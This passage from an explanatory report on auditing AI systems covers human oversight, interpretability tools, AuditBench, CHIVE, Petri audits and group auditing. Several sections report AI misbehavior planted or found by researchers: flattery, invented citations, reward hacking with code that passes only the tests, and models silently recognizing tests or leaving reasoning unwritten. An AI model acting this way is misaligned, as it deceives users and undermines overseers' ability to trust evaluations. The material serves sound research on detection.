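As a simple precaution, which Park and colleagues did not test, auditors could write down a few ideas before the tool shows any suggestions. One student said the suggestions were very helpful as a starting point but less useful when they already had a clear idea. Auditors who write first would keep their own ideas and could still get help when they ran out.

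### Judging answers from a model that is usually right

An AI assistant's mistakes matter less if people catch them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to measure how well people do this. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%.

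In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first guessed alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers. The researchers told some people about a bonus for good questioning strategies, but this made no significant difference.

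In the second experiment, participants had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

| Experiment | What people had | Accuracy |
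|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing (first guess) | 55% |
| First | Conversation with the model | 69% |
| First | Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second | The model's answer and web research | 74% |
| Second | The model's answer, web research and AI guidance | 73% |
| Second | Web research only (ten people) | 73% |

Neither kind of extra help significantly improved overall accuracy, and every group in the table averaged below the 75% that came from always agreeing. In the first experiment, people who talked to the model reached 71% overall, significantly worse than the model alone.

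Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for an auditor, though, because someone who always agrees with the model scores 75% and finds none of its errors. In the first experiment, each of the 192 people saw exactly one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. To reach 71% overall, people must have answered about 82% of the other 576 questions correctly, and so rejected about 100 right answers. When people disagreed with the model's original answer, they were therefore right about 40% of the time.

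Of the 72 errors people caught, 20 took no careful questioning because the model gave the right answer when the person talked to it. In 40 other cases, people drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Auditors can use the same technique, but it will fail against a model that repeats its mistakes consistently.

The arguments for both answers may have helped on the questions that matter most, the ones the model had got wrong. People who read the arguments did better on these questions, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The research guidance brought no such benefit. Experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of freelancers, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers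 paid a bonus for each correct answer and changed some instructions.

Web research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. If they were weighing reliable evidence correctly, research should on average have made them less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias. They suggest that people may have found support for one of the model's claims and taken it as support for its conclusion. However, GPT-4 learned largely from web text, so it may have made mistakes on the questions where easily found pages are misleading. An unbiased person reading the same pages could also have become more confident in a wrong answer.

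To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who saw the model's answer with people who didn't. The ten people who used only web research provide weak evidence, because they were so few and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them at random. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answer, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may bring people's accuracy closer to the model's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones.

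Current models are right much more often than the old ones in these experiments, which makes the auditor's job harder. If a model is right 95% of the time and people still reject 18% of its correct answers while catching 37.5% of its errors, they will reject about nine correct answers for every error they catch. Most people would respond by disagreeing less, and would then miss more of the remaining errors.

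### Help that leaves the judgment to the auditor

Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about from help that replaces part of their thinking. Suggested messages are mostly the first kind, because the auditor still has to choose one and interpret the reply. A finished verdict or report is the second kind, because the auditor only has to decide whether to approve it. Recchia's experiments support part of this distinction, since arguments for both answers seemed to help people catch errors. But the research guidance didn't help, even though it was also material to think about, so the quality of the material matters too.

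The order of steps is easier to control. If the retailer's auditor records a verdict before seeing the detector's, the team can compare two separate judgments. Park and colleagues' tool for practitioners already displays both judgments when they differ, but these are less informative if the auditor has seen the detector's answer first. Recording a verdict first takes longer, but Mohammadzadeh (2026) argues in *Designing for Friction* that such effort can be useful. The example given is masking parts of personal photographs and thinking about how a model's captions changed.

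A team can also directly measure how much an auditor defers to the detector's flags. The retailer could take 40 conversations whose refund deadlines it has already checked, 20 wrong and 20 right, flag them all, and mix them into the auditor's work. Suppose the auditor confirms 19 of the 20 real errors but also 12 of the 20 false alarms. The auditor is then only about 1.6 times (19/12) as likely to confirm a real error as a false alarm, so a confirmation adds little evidence beyond the detector's flag.

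## What explanations and interpretability tools add to an audit

Masking, filtering and AI-written suggestions all work on a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who has seen the retailer's assistant give a wrong refund deadline would also like to know what led to it. Researchers have built many tools for this. Some explain a single output, and others translate part of a model's internal activity into a form people can read.

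An explanation or interpretability tool could help an auditor notice a failure nobody suspected or check an existing suspicion. It may do one of these well and the other badly.

### What the auditor sees

A heatmap colors the parts of an input by how strongly they influenced the output. On an X-ray of a hand, the brightest patch might cover a wrist bone or a hospital's label in the corner. An auditor will naturally guess that the model relies on whatever is bright. But Fel (2024) points out in *Sparks of Explainability* that a heatmap shows which areas influenced the model, not which features of those areas it used. If the wrist is bright, the model could be responding to the shape of the bone or to the contrast of the picture. Fel found that heatmaps helped real users spot simple biases but were of little use in complex cases.

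Concept examples are other inputs that produce similar activity inside the model. If a photograph of someone on a railway line brings up five more photographs of people close to tracks, the auditor may conclude that the model responds to closeness. But the photographs may also share sunny weather, and the examples don't show which shared feature matters. Concept scores measure how much the model's output depends on a particular concept, such as stripes. The auditor has to supply examples of each concept, so the scores cover only concepts the auditor thinks of.

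Sparse autoencoders produce a long list of features, and auditors need a way to browse them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a browsing tool, SAEfarer, and tried it on a model that sorts news articles into four topics. At one stage, the model represents each token with 768 numbers. The autoencoder re-expresses these numbers using 6,144 features, only eight of which can be active for any token. One feature, for example, responds to sports statistics. For each feature, the auditor sees the snippets that activate it most and a table of the model's right and wrong answers on articles that contain it.

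SAEfarer can also rank features by the model's error rate, which gives the auditor the hypothesis that the model fails on articles with a high-ranked feature. Such a ranking involves thousands of comparisons. Suppose a model gets 5% of articles wrong, and 1,000 features each appear in 20 articles. Even if no feature is related to the errors, about 16 will show an error rate of 20% or more by chance.

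Five PhD students tried SAEfarer in a pilot study, and several wanted to see whole articles because they couldn't tell from a few words whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. Some features had no clear meaning. Pasting a snippet back into the tool didn't always activate the same feature, because the words around the snippet also affect whether it activates. The students liked the tool, but nobody did the same task without it, so the pilot can't show whether it helps people find more failures or different ones.

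The newest tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One turns a set of activations into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. An auditor can easily read the description and form a hypothesis about what the model has inferred, such as a user's occupation. But a fluent description may be partly wrong, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truth. A similar tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers an auditor's questions about another model's activations.

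### Data scientists who trusted the charts

People can misread much simpler explanations than these. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reported how 11 data scientists used charts of how much each piece of information contributed to a model's predictions. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

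The researchers asked a question aimed at each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Even so, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense.

Participants did best on the problems they could spot with the least help from the charts. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model built on 1994 data would work today, and eight realized that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve it. They noticed the other four problems (the false ages, duplicate job categories, two features carrying the same information, and arbitrary ranges for working hours) only 11 times out of a possible 44.

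Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people and showed about half of them charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favorably for deployment.

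Everyone in both studies had charts, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without them. The studies did find that an explanation can reassure people who have not understood it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a flaw the user isn't looking for. They added a hospital label, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the model learned to use it as a shortcut. To confirm this, they added the same cue to other images and called a model flawed if it switched to that class more than 85% of the time.

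When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps and concept scores could reveal that a model relied on a label or stripes in the images. Neither method detected reliance on the blur well, even when the researchers knew about it. An auditor who doesn't suspect the label has no reason to select images that contain it, and on ordinary images the explanations gave no reliable sign of the flaw. Heatmaps also produced false alarms, often highlighting a label that the model ignored.

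The flaw left some trace in the heatmaps for ordinary images. With hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods produced heatmaps for flawed models that were only weakly similar to those for normal models (0.35 to 0.39, where identical heatmaps score 1). But an auditor usually has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so they probably wouldn't recognize a slightly unusual heatmap as a sign of the flaw.

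The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
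|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the flawed model one point below the normal one, while people with no explanation rated the two the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, though not enough to make people reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues are slightly more pessimistic, concluding that none of the explanations works for people who have had no warning.

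An auditor who suspects that the label affects the model's answer can add it to other images and see whether the answer changes. The researchers used this check themselves, and it is simpler than any of these explanations.

### Repetition that people don't mind

To learn from concept examples, a person has to notice when an irrelevant feature keeps repeating and recognize that as a bad sign. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people do this. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, which a simulated AI had classified as dangerous or not dangerous. Each photograph came with five concept images meant to show what the AI had responded to. For each feature, either all five images matched the photograph or only two or three did. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

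| Feature | Average rating when all five images match | Average rating when two or three match |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

If the same background appeared in all five concept images, the AI was relying on something unrelated to danger and might fail in a new place, so participants should have rated it lower. On average, repeating the background made no significant difference to their ratings. Only five of the 59 people rated the AI at least five points higher when backgrounds varied, while 14 preferred repeated backgrounds and 40 showed no clear preference.

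When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants preferred the background to repeat. An AI would produce that combination if it had learned to recognize a location instead of a danger, so participants were rewarding the shortcut an auditor would want to find.

An instruction video had explained that overly similar images raise doubts about whether an AI can handle new situations. The backgrounds also repeated exactly, which should be easier to notice than, say, sunny weather in every image. But the participants were not experts, and they rated how well the AI had done its job, not which features it used. Some may have noticed the repetition but ignored it because backgrounds don't affect how dangerous something is. People might do better if asked to list everything the images had in common.

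### How much an explanation could help

Explanations have also been disappointing outside auditing. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, but the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what some explanations can add. Let x be an input, ŷ the model's output, and z an explanation that software computes from x and ŷ. Let R be the best average result that a perfect reasoner could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

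R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing for a perfect reasoner because everything in it comes from information the reasoner already has. It can still help real people notice something they would have overlooked.

White-box tools can still be useful in audits despite this result. The perfect reasoner in the proof already knows how inputs, outputs and explanations relate to the truth, but an auditor who has read 300 conversations is still learning how the model behaves. The model's internal activity may contain evidence about conversations the auditor hasn't read. Guo and colleagues' advice still applies, which is to name the decision that an explanation should improve, such as whether to release a model, and then measure whether people decide better with it.

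### Searching 56 models for planted behaviors

Auditing experiments with people are hard to repeat, because participants can't search for a hidden behavior again once they know what it is. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an investigator agent instead of people. Sheshadri and colleagues do mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

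The most successful tools were black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply. Each also had an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote varied inputs and the tool ran them all.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
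|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and ready-made transcript summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The summaries came from Petri, a separate auditing agent that had already tested each model in 106 scenarios. They covered the 50 conversations that Petri had scored as most concerning or strange. Honesty steering is a white-box tool that changes a model's activations to push it toward more honest answers.

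Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. In the group easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

Feature readouts from a sparse autoencoder gave little benefit overall but seemed to help with one model, which was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this skepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the readouts. The readouts included features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

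A difference that large has a p-value of about 0.016. But 56 models and 12 tools allow 672 such comparisons, and chance alone could produce as many as ten differences that large. The agent's transcript is better evidence because it shows the agent following up on the features. Even so, assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each revealed the same behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

Petri's summaries changed which behaviors the agent found. With chat alone, the agent identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but with the summaries it did so in only 37 of 64. For models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong, success rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. The overall success rate fell by less than five percentage points, so a team that looked only at the average would miss both changes.

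### Why the agent wasted good evidence

A tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

The agent under-used its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words the model would probably have used anyway. With the ordinary version of a tool, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that the assisted version reliably revealed. In foraging terms, the agent barely searched a rich patch nearby, and the assisted versions enriched that patch by preparing varied inputs in advance.

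Tools also distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. In the easiest group, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11. Both tools gave the agent leads that looked promising but yielded little, much as fighting distracted the StarCraft students from new bases. The agent's reliance on the summaries also resembles the anchoring that some students described after seeing AI suggestions.

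Finally, the agent sometimes had the right evidence but didn't turn it into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The feature readouts included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. These are failures of sensemaking, and more evidence would not necessarily have fixed them.

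These comparisons between agents and people are only analogies. A person might avoid a tool because it is tedious or because a colleague distrusts it, but the agent has neither reason. People can also learn over several weeks which tools work, whereas the agent started afresh each time. And a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten, which would make a poor audit report. AuditBench's percentages therefore don't predict how well people would do with the same tools. But people in other experiments made similar mistakes, so a team testing a new tool on human auditors should check for all three problems.

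### Explanations as predictions

When researchers plant a behavior in a model, they can check an auditor's guess against what they planted. For behavior that nobody planted, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model was given a short function that picks a random number using two settings, "max" and "min". With these set to 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigator agent renamed the settings "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names were therefore causing the mistake, and an auditor with an explanation that identified them as the cause could have predicted the effect of changing them.

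Karvonen and colleagues automated this process in a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each of many thousands of prompts, and an investigator agent looks for unexpected behavior. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

The researchers used these results to test three white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. Another language model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with one of the tools. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

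None of the tools improved the predictions, either across the two audited models or across predictors from three companies. The tools influenced the predictors' answers, but the cases where they misled offset the cases where they helped. This is probably because the tools described what was present in the model's activity without showing what caused what. When an edit changed the behavior, the sentence descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

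By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders helped investigator agents uncover the problem in a deliberately misaligned model. The results may differ because researchers planted that problem through training, while CHIVE studies behavior that nobody planted. The tasks also differ, since the predictor in CHIVE's test only has to judge a specific hypothesis it is given, while an investigator agent has to come up with one. A description can help the agent do that even if it doesn't identify causes. The agent can then test the hypothesis with an edit.

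Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow their predictors to test edits, since that would have given away the answer. Auditors have no such restriction.

### The same model with a different briefing

An automated auditor's results can also depend on what it reads before it starts. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test AI coding agents for three kinds of bad behavior: obeying harmful instructions, supporting a bad code change under pressure from a user, and reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. They paired each of two auditor models with each of two target models, and usually ran 20 audits per pair and condition. Three other language models scored each audit from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behavior.

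In some audits, the auditor could consult a real software project to make its scenarios more realistic. This lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs already scored near the minimum. In other audits, the auditor could read records of the target model's behavior on a related benchmark. This raised the reward-hacking score in all four pairs, including from 1.7 to 6.1 in one pair.

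Scores rose nearly as much when the auditor received no records, only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, so most of the increase did not depend on clues in the records about the model's weaknesses. The abstract probably gave the auditor a better idea of what reward hacking looks like and how to provoke it. The increase also disappeared when the researchers described the behavior differently. Neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors.

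A low score may mean that a model rarely cheats, or that the auditor didn't know how to give it a good opportunity to cheat. The software project may have had its effect by tying the auditor to one setting, which left it less freedom to invent tempting situations. A team comparing two models should at least give the auditor the same briefing for both. It should also try several briefings before treating a low score as reassuring, since a single paragraph of background can change the result.

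### What models leave unsaid

AuditBench's best tools relied on what models write, but Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An auditor who reads only transcripts would then miss more of the reasoning behind a model's decisions.

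This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the year to December 2026. Its main aim had been to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. The team now focuses more on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate incidents in which AI systems behave badly, which often depends on finding out what the model was responding to when it acted.

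White-box tools have already helped researchers investigate whether a model has silently recognized a test, which transcripts can't settle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. The descriptions these tools produced indicated that Claude sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so, and the researchers supported this finding with independent methods. An auditor who reads such a description can make the scenario look more like ordinary use, run it again, and see whether the model still behaves well.

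## What many auditors find together, and how to estimate what they miss

An auditor's tools and personal experience both affect what they notice. Someone who once lost a refund because of a wrong date will probably check the assistant's dates, while another person reads past them. A team can use these differences to find more failures. It can also estimate how many failures nobody has found by checking how much its members' findings overlap.

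### How experience guides the search

DeVos and colleagues recruited 23 everyday users of search engines and social media, chosen for their varied backgrounds. Each spent about an hour looking for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers assigned some searches, such as pictures of a wedding or a librarian, and participants thought of others. For the next two weeks, participants kept a diary of possible cases of such bias they came across online. Some later joined one of four workshops to discuss these reports.

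Participants made 160 diary reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. Seventeen of the 23 participants drew on their own background, people they knew or things they had seen in the media. One who identified as plus-size noticed how little body size varied in pictures of a "group of people". Another searched for "maid" because of the film *The Help*. Participants also raised problems the researchers had not anticipated, such as the absence of disabled people from wedding pictures.

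Participants' experience also influenced how they interpreted results. Looking at results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Seeing one or two pictures of a group sometimes convinced people that it was represented and sometimes that it was neglected. A few people treated the results as evidence about the world, which would keep them from discovering if the pictures were misleading. One saw mostly women in the pictures for an occupation and concluded that mostly women did that job.

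The number of reports reflects how many problems people suspected, which may differ from the number that existed. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 per report for up to six reports, and nobody checked the reports against an independent standard. The researchers also saw signs of confirmation bias. Some people searched for a bias they expected and concluded, on little evidence, that they had found it.

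### Who rates a biased result as harmful

In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in a much larger group of 2,179 people in the US. They showed participants four sets of image search results. Earlier researchers had identified three of the sets as biased, and the fourth showed flowers or trees. Participants rated the harm in each set on a seven-point scale, then answered questions about their identity, experiences and knowledge.

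The percentages in the table are the shares of people who rated the results somewhat, very or totally harmful, first within the group and then among everyone else. The number in brackets is the odds ratio for giving a higher rating, after adjusting for the other factors. An odds ratio of 1.9 would raise a 50% chance to about 66%.

| People whose | Doctors or professors, all men | Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | Babies or CEOs, all white |
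|---|---|---|---|
| Gender is marginalized | 69% vs 45% (1.9) | 42% vs 24% (1.6) | 75% vs 56% (1.8) |
| Sexual orientation is marginalized | 67% vs 57% (1.3) | 47% vs 28% (1.8) | 76% vs 62% (1.5) |
| Race is marginalized | 55% vs 62% (0.9) | 28% vs 35% (0.8) | 63% vs 66% (1.0) |

Gender and sexual orientation made a clear difference, even for biases that did not concern the person's own group. Race did not have this effect. People from marginalized racial groups rated the wedding and couple pictures significantly lower than other participants did, but rated the remaining pictures similarly. Kingsley and colleagues suggest that people may excuse other biases when they see enough racial diversity, but this can't explain the ratings of pictures in which everyone was white. The analysis also combined all non-white participants, which could hide differences between groups.

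People who had faced more everyday discrimination gave higher ratings (odds ratios of about 1.3 to 1.5), as did people with friends or relatives of a marginalized gender or sexual orientation (1.3 to 1.4). Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

The results for awareness of societal bias are harder to interpret. Kingsley and colleagues conclude that awareness raises ratings, but for the babies and CEOs, the odds of a higher rating did not rise steadily with awareness. Compared with people who were "not aware at all", those "not very aware" had about 11 times the odds, and those "very aware" had about five times. The margins of error are also wide.

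A high rating also doesn't show that a participant would have discovered the bias, because participants saw the biased pictures without having to search for them. The analysis covered only the biased sets, so a person who considers everything harmful would look like an excellent auditor, and pictures of flowers are too innocuous to expose that habit. A better test would include pictures of people in which nothing is wrong.

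The written explanations are more directly useful to an audit team. The researchers sampled 108 explanations from people who saw no harm. In 31 of them, the writer called the results diverse enough, often because they had considered only race. One person approved of the wedding pictures for showing several races, "although there are more straight couples". If everyone on a team checks for the same thing, they can all miss the same failure.

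### Building on each other's tests

Users sometimes audit a system together without anyone organizing them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 cases in which people detected, investigated or tried to understand harmful behavior in systems they used day to day.

One case began in 2020, when a Twitter user posted a wide screenshot of two people and noticed that the automatic preview showed only the one with lighter skin. The user swapped their positions and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that the program might be selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background,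 the contrast and the number of people.

Twitter had tested the cropping program for bias before using it, but users then interacted with it in ways the company had not anticipated. After the protests, Twitter announced that it would rely less on automatic cropping.

An auditor working alone often leaves out the tie test. Here, someone with no attachment to the original hypothesis proposed a rival, and the next test distinguished between the two, much as short messages about two orders distinguish between the retailer's two explanations.

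Public posts are a biased sample of the tests people run. Suppose 1,000 people each test one pair of faces on a program that picks a face at random, and 500 see it pick the lighter one. If half of those 500 post their result but only a tenth of the others do, 250 posts will show the lighter face and 50 the darker one. The lighter face will appear to be chosen 83% of the time, even though the program has no preference. A group can prevent this by choosing its test pictures in advance and posting every result.

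Publicity is also a poor guide to whether a group is right. Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums and filed nearly 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site calculated their score as 2.5 out of 10. They had no forum, so they tested the site separately and complained in their reviews. They were right, and the site later lowered its minimum score to 1, but they got little publicity.

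Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp campaign attracted more attention because people worked together and their livelihoods were at stake. The two claims also needed different evidence. A single guest could demonstrate the minimum score by entering the lowest marks. Proving the claim about Yelp required comparing businesses that advertised with similar ones that didn't, and a forum of aggrieved owners can't provide that comparison. Shen and colleagues found their cases through news and social media, so they probably missed many group audits that came to nothing.

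### Forty-five students and a forum

*WeAudit* tested a more organized version of this process. Forty-five students spent 40 minutes looking for harmful behavior in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They could compare the results of two prompts side by side, read worked examples and see which topics other people had covered. For the next three weeks, they could discuss each other's reports on a forum.

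The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside pictures of "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality.

Seventeen students posted 62 comments on 43 of the reports. Some comments expressed surprise, and others added evidence, disagreed or suggested solutions. For example, one student objected to a report about angry people by pointing out that the men and women had very similar expressions. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had written only one or two reports, so people who contributed little to the search did more work through the forum. Discussion helped people interpret failures, but the study can't show that it helped them find more, because no group worked without the forum and the discussion followed the main audit session.

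Ten practitioners who evaluated generative AI for a living reviewed the reports. They valued the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom, and a checkbox showing whether a problem affected the reporter personally. Several said they would use comments that expressed surprise to decide what to fix first, partly because surprise predicts which failures will cause trouble on social media. Ranking fixes this way could favor the company's reputation over the people harmed. The audit did not cover the practitioners' own products, so they were imagining how they would use the reports.

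They thought disagreements in the comments could supplement majority votes, and the study shows why votes alone can mislead. The researchers asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter found an output harmful, and on average about 80% could. In a few cases, most workers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reporters came from marginalized groups with few members among the workers. If so, a majority vote would discard the findings that depended most on one person's experience.

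### What sharing costs

In *WeAudit*, students who read more worked examples reported more problems per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but this may be because keen students did more of both. Students who read many examples also tended to submit close variations on them. One student saw an example comparing "professional" with "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots.

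Showing people what others had covered was meant to steer them toward different topics, and 12 of the 45 said it had nudged them toward neglected ones. Even so, race and gender accounted for 69% of the labels for affected groups. Nobody labeled a report as concerning both age and sexual orientation, for example.

A group loses some advantages of independent work once its members start sharing their findings. Averaging the intelligence analysts' separate answers about the four tribes improved accuracy, and people who read the same slice of errors often proposed different hypotheses. Even without AI help, the 71 students who audited a shopping assistant together covered every kind of failure on the researchers' lists. They might have covered less if they had all started from one student's list.

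A team can keep most of the benefits of both independent work and discussion if auditors search alone and hand in their lists before they see anyone else's. Searching alone produces a variety of ideas, and in the later discussion auditors can still suggest rival explanations and point out missing comparisons. Separate lists also let the team estimate what everyone missed.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

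Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of animals in a forest. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have included a large share of the population.

According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Mills brought the idea to software in 1972 by planting artificial faults and counting how many a tester found. A year later, Basin replaced the planted faults with a second tester. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the idea's use in software inspection, where several people read the same document for faults, to 1992.

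Suppose one auditor finds 20 failures, a second finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The first auditor found 6 of the second auditor's 15, or 40%. If that is also the share of all failures that the first auditor found, then 20 is 40% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, with n₁ and n₂ failures on the two lists and m on both,

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

where N̂ is the estimated total. The auditors have seen 20 + 15 − 6, or 29 different failures, so about 21 remain.

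Now suppose both auditors follow the same suggestion tool. They still find 20 and 15 failures, but 12 are on both lists. The estimated total falls to 20 × 15 / 12, or 25, and the auditors have found 23. The audit seems 92% complete, although it found six fewer failures than the earlier audit, which seemed 58% complete.

Even when every assumption holds, an estimate from two short lists is rough. If two independent auditors find 20 and 15 of 50 equally visible failures, the overlap will be between 4 and 8 about 89% of the time. An overlap of 4 gives an estimate of 75 failures, and an overlap of 8 gives 38. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore prefer a confidence interval to a single number.

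### What makes the estimate too high or too low

The formula assumes that the auditors work independently, that every failure is equally easy to find, that the set of failures stays the same, and that the auditors' lists are correct. The table shows what happens on average when one of these assumptions is false. In every row, the true number of failures at the start is 50.

| Situation | First list | Second list | On both | Seen | Estimated total |
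|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 20 | 15 | 6 | 29 | 50 |
| Auditors follow the same suggestions | 20 | 15 | 12 | 23 | 25 |
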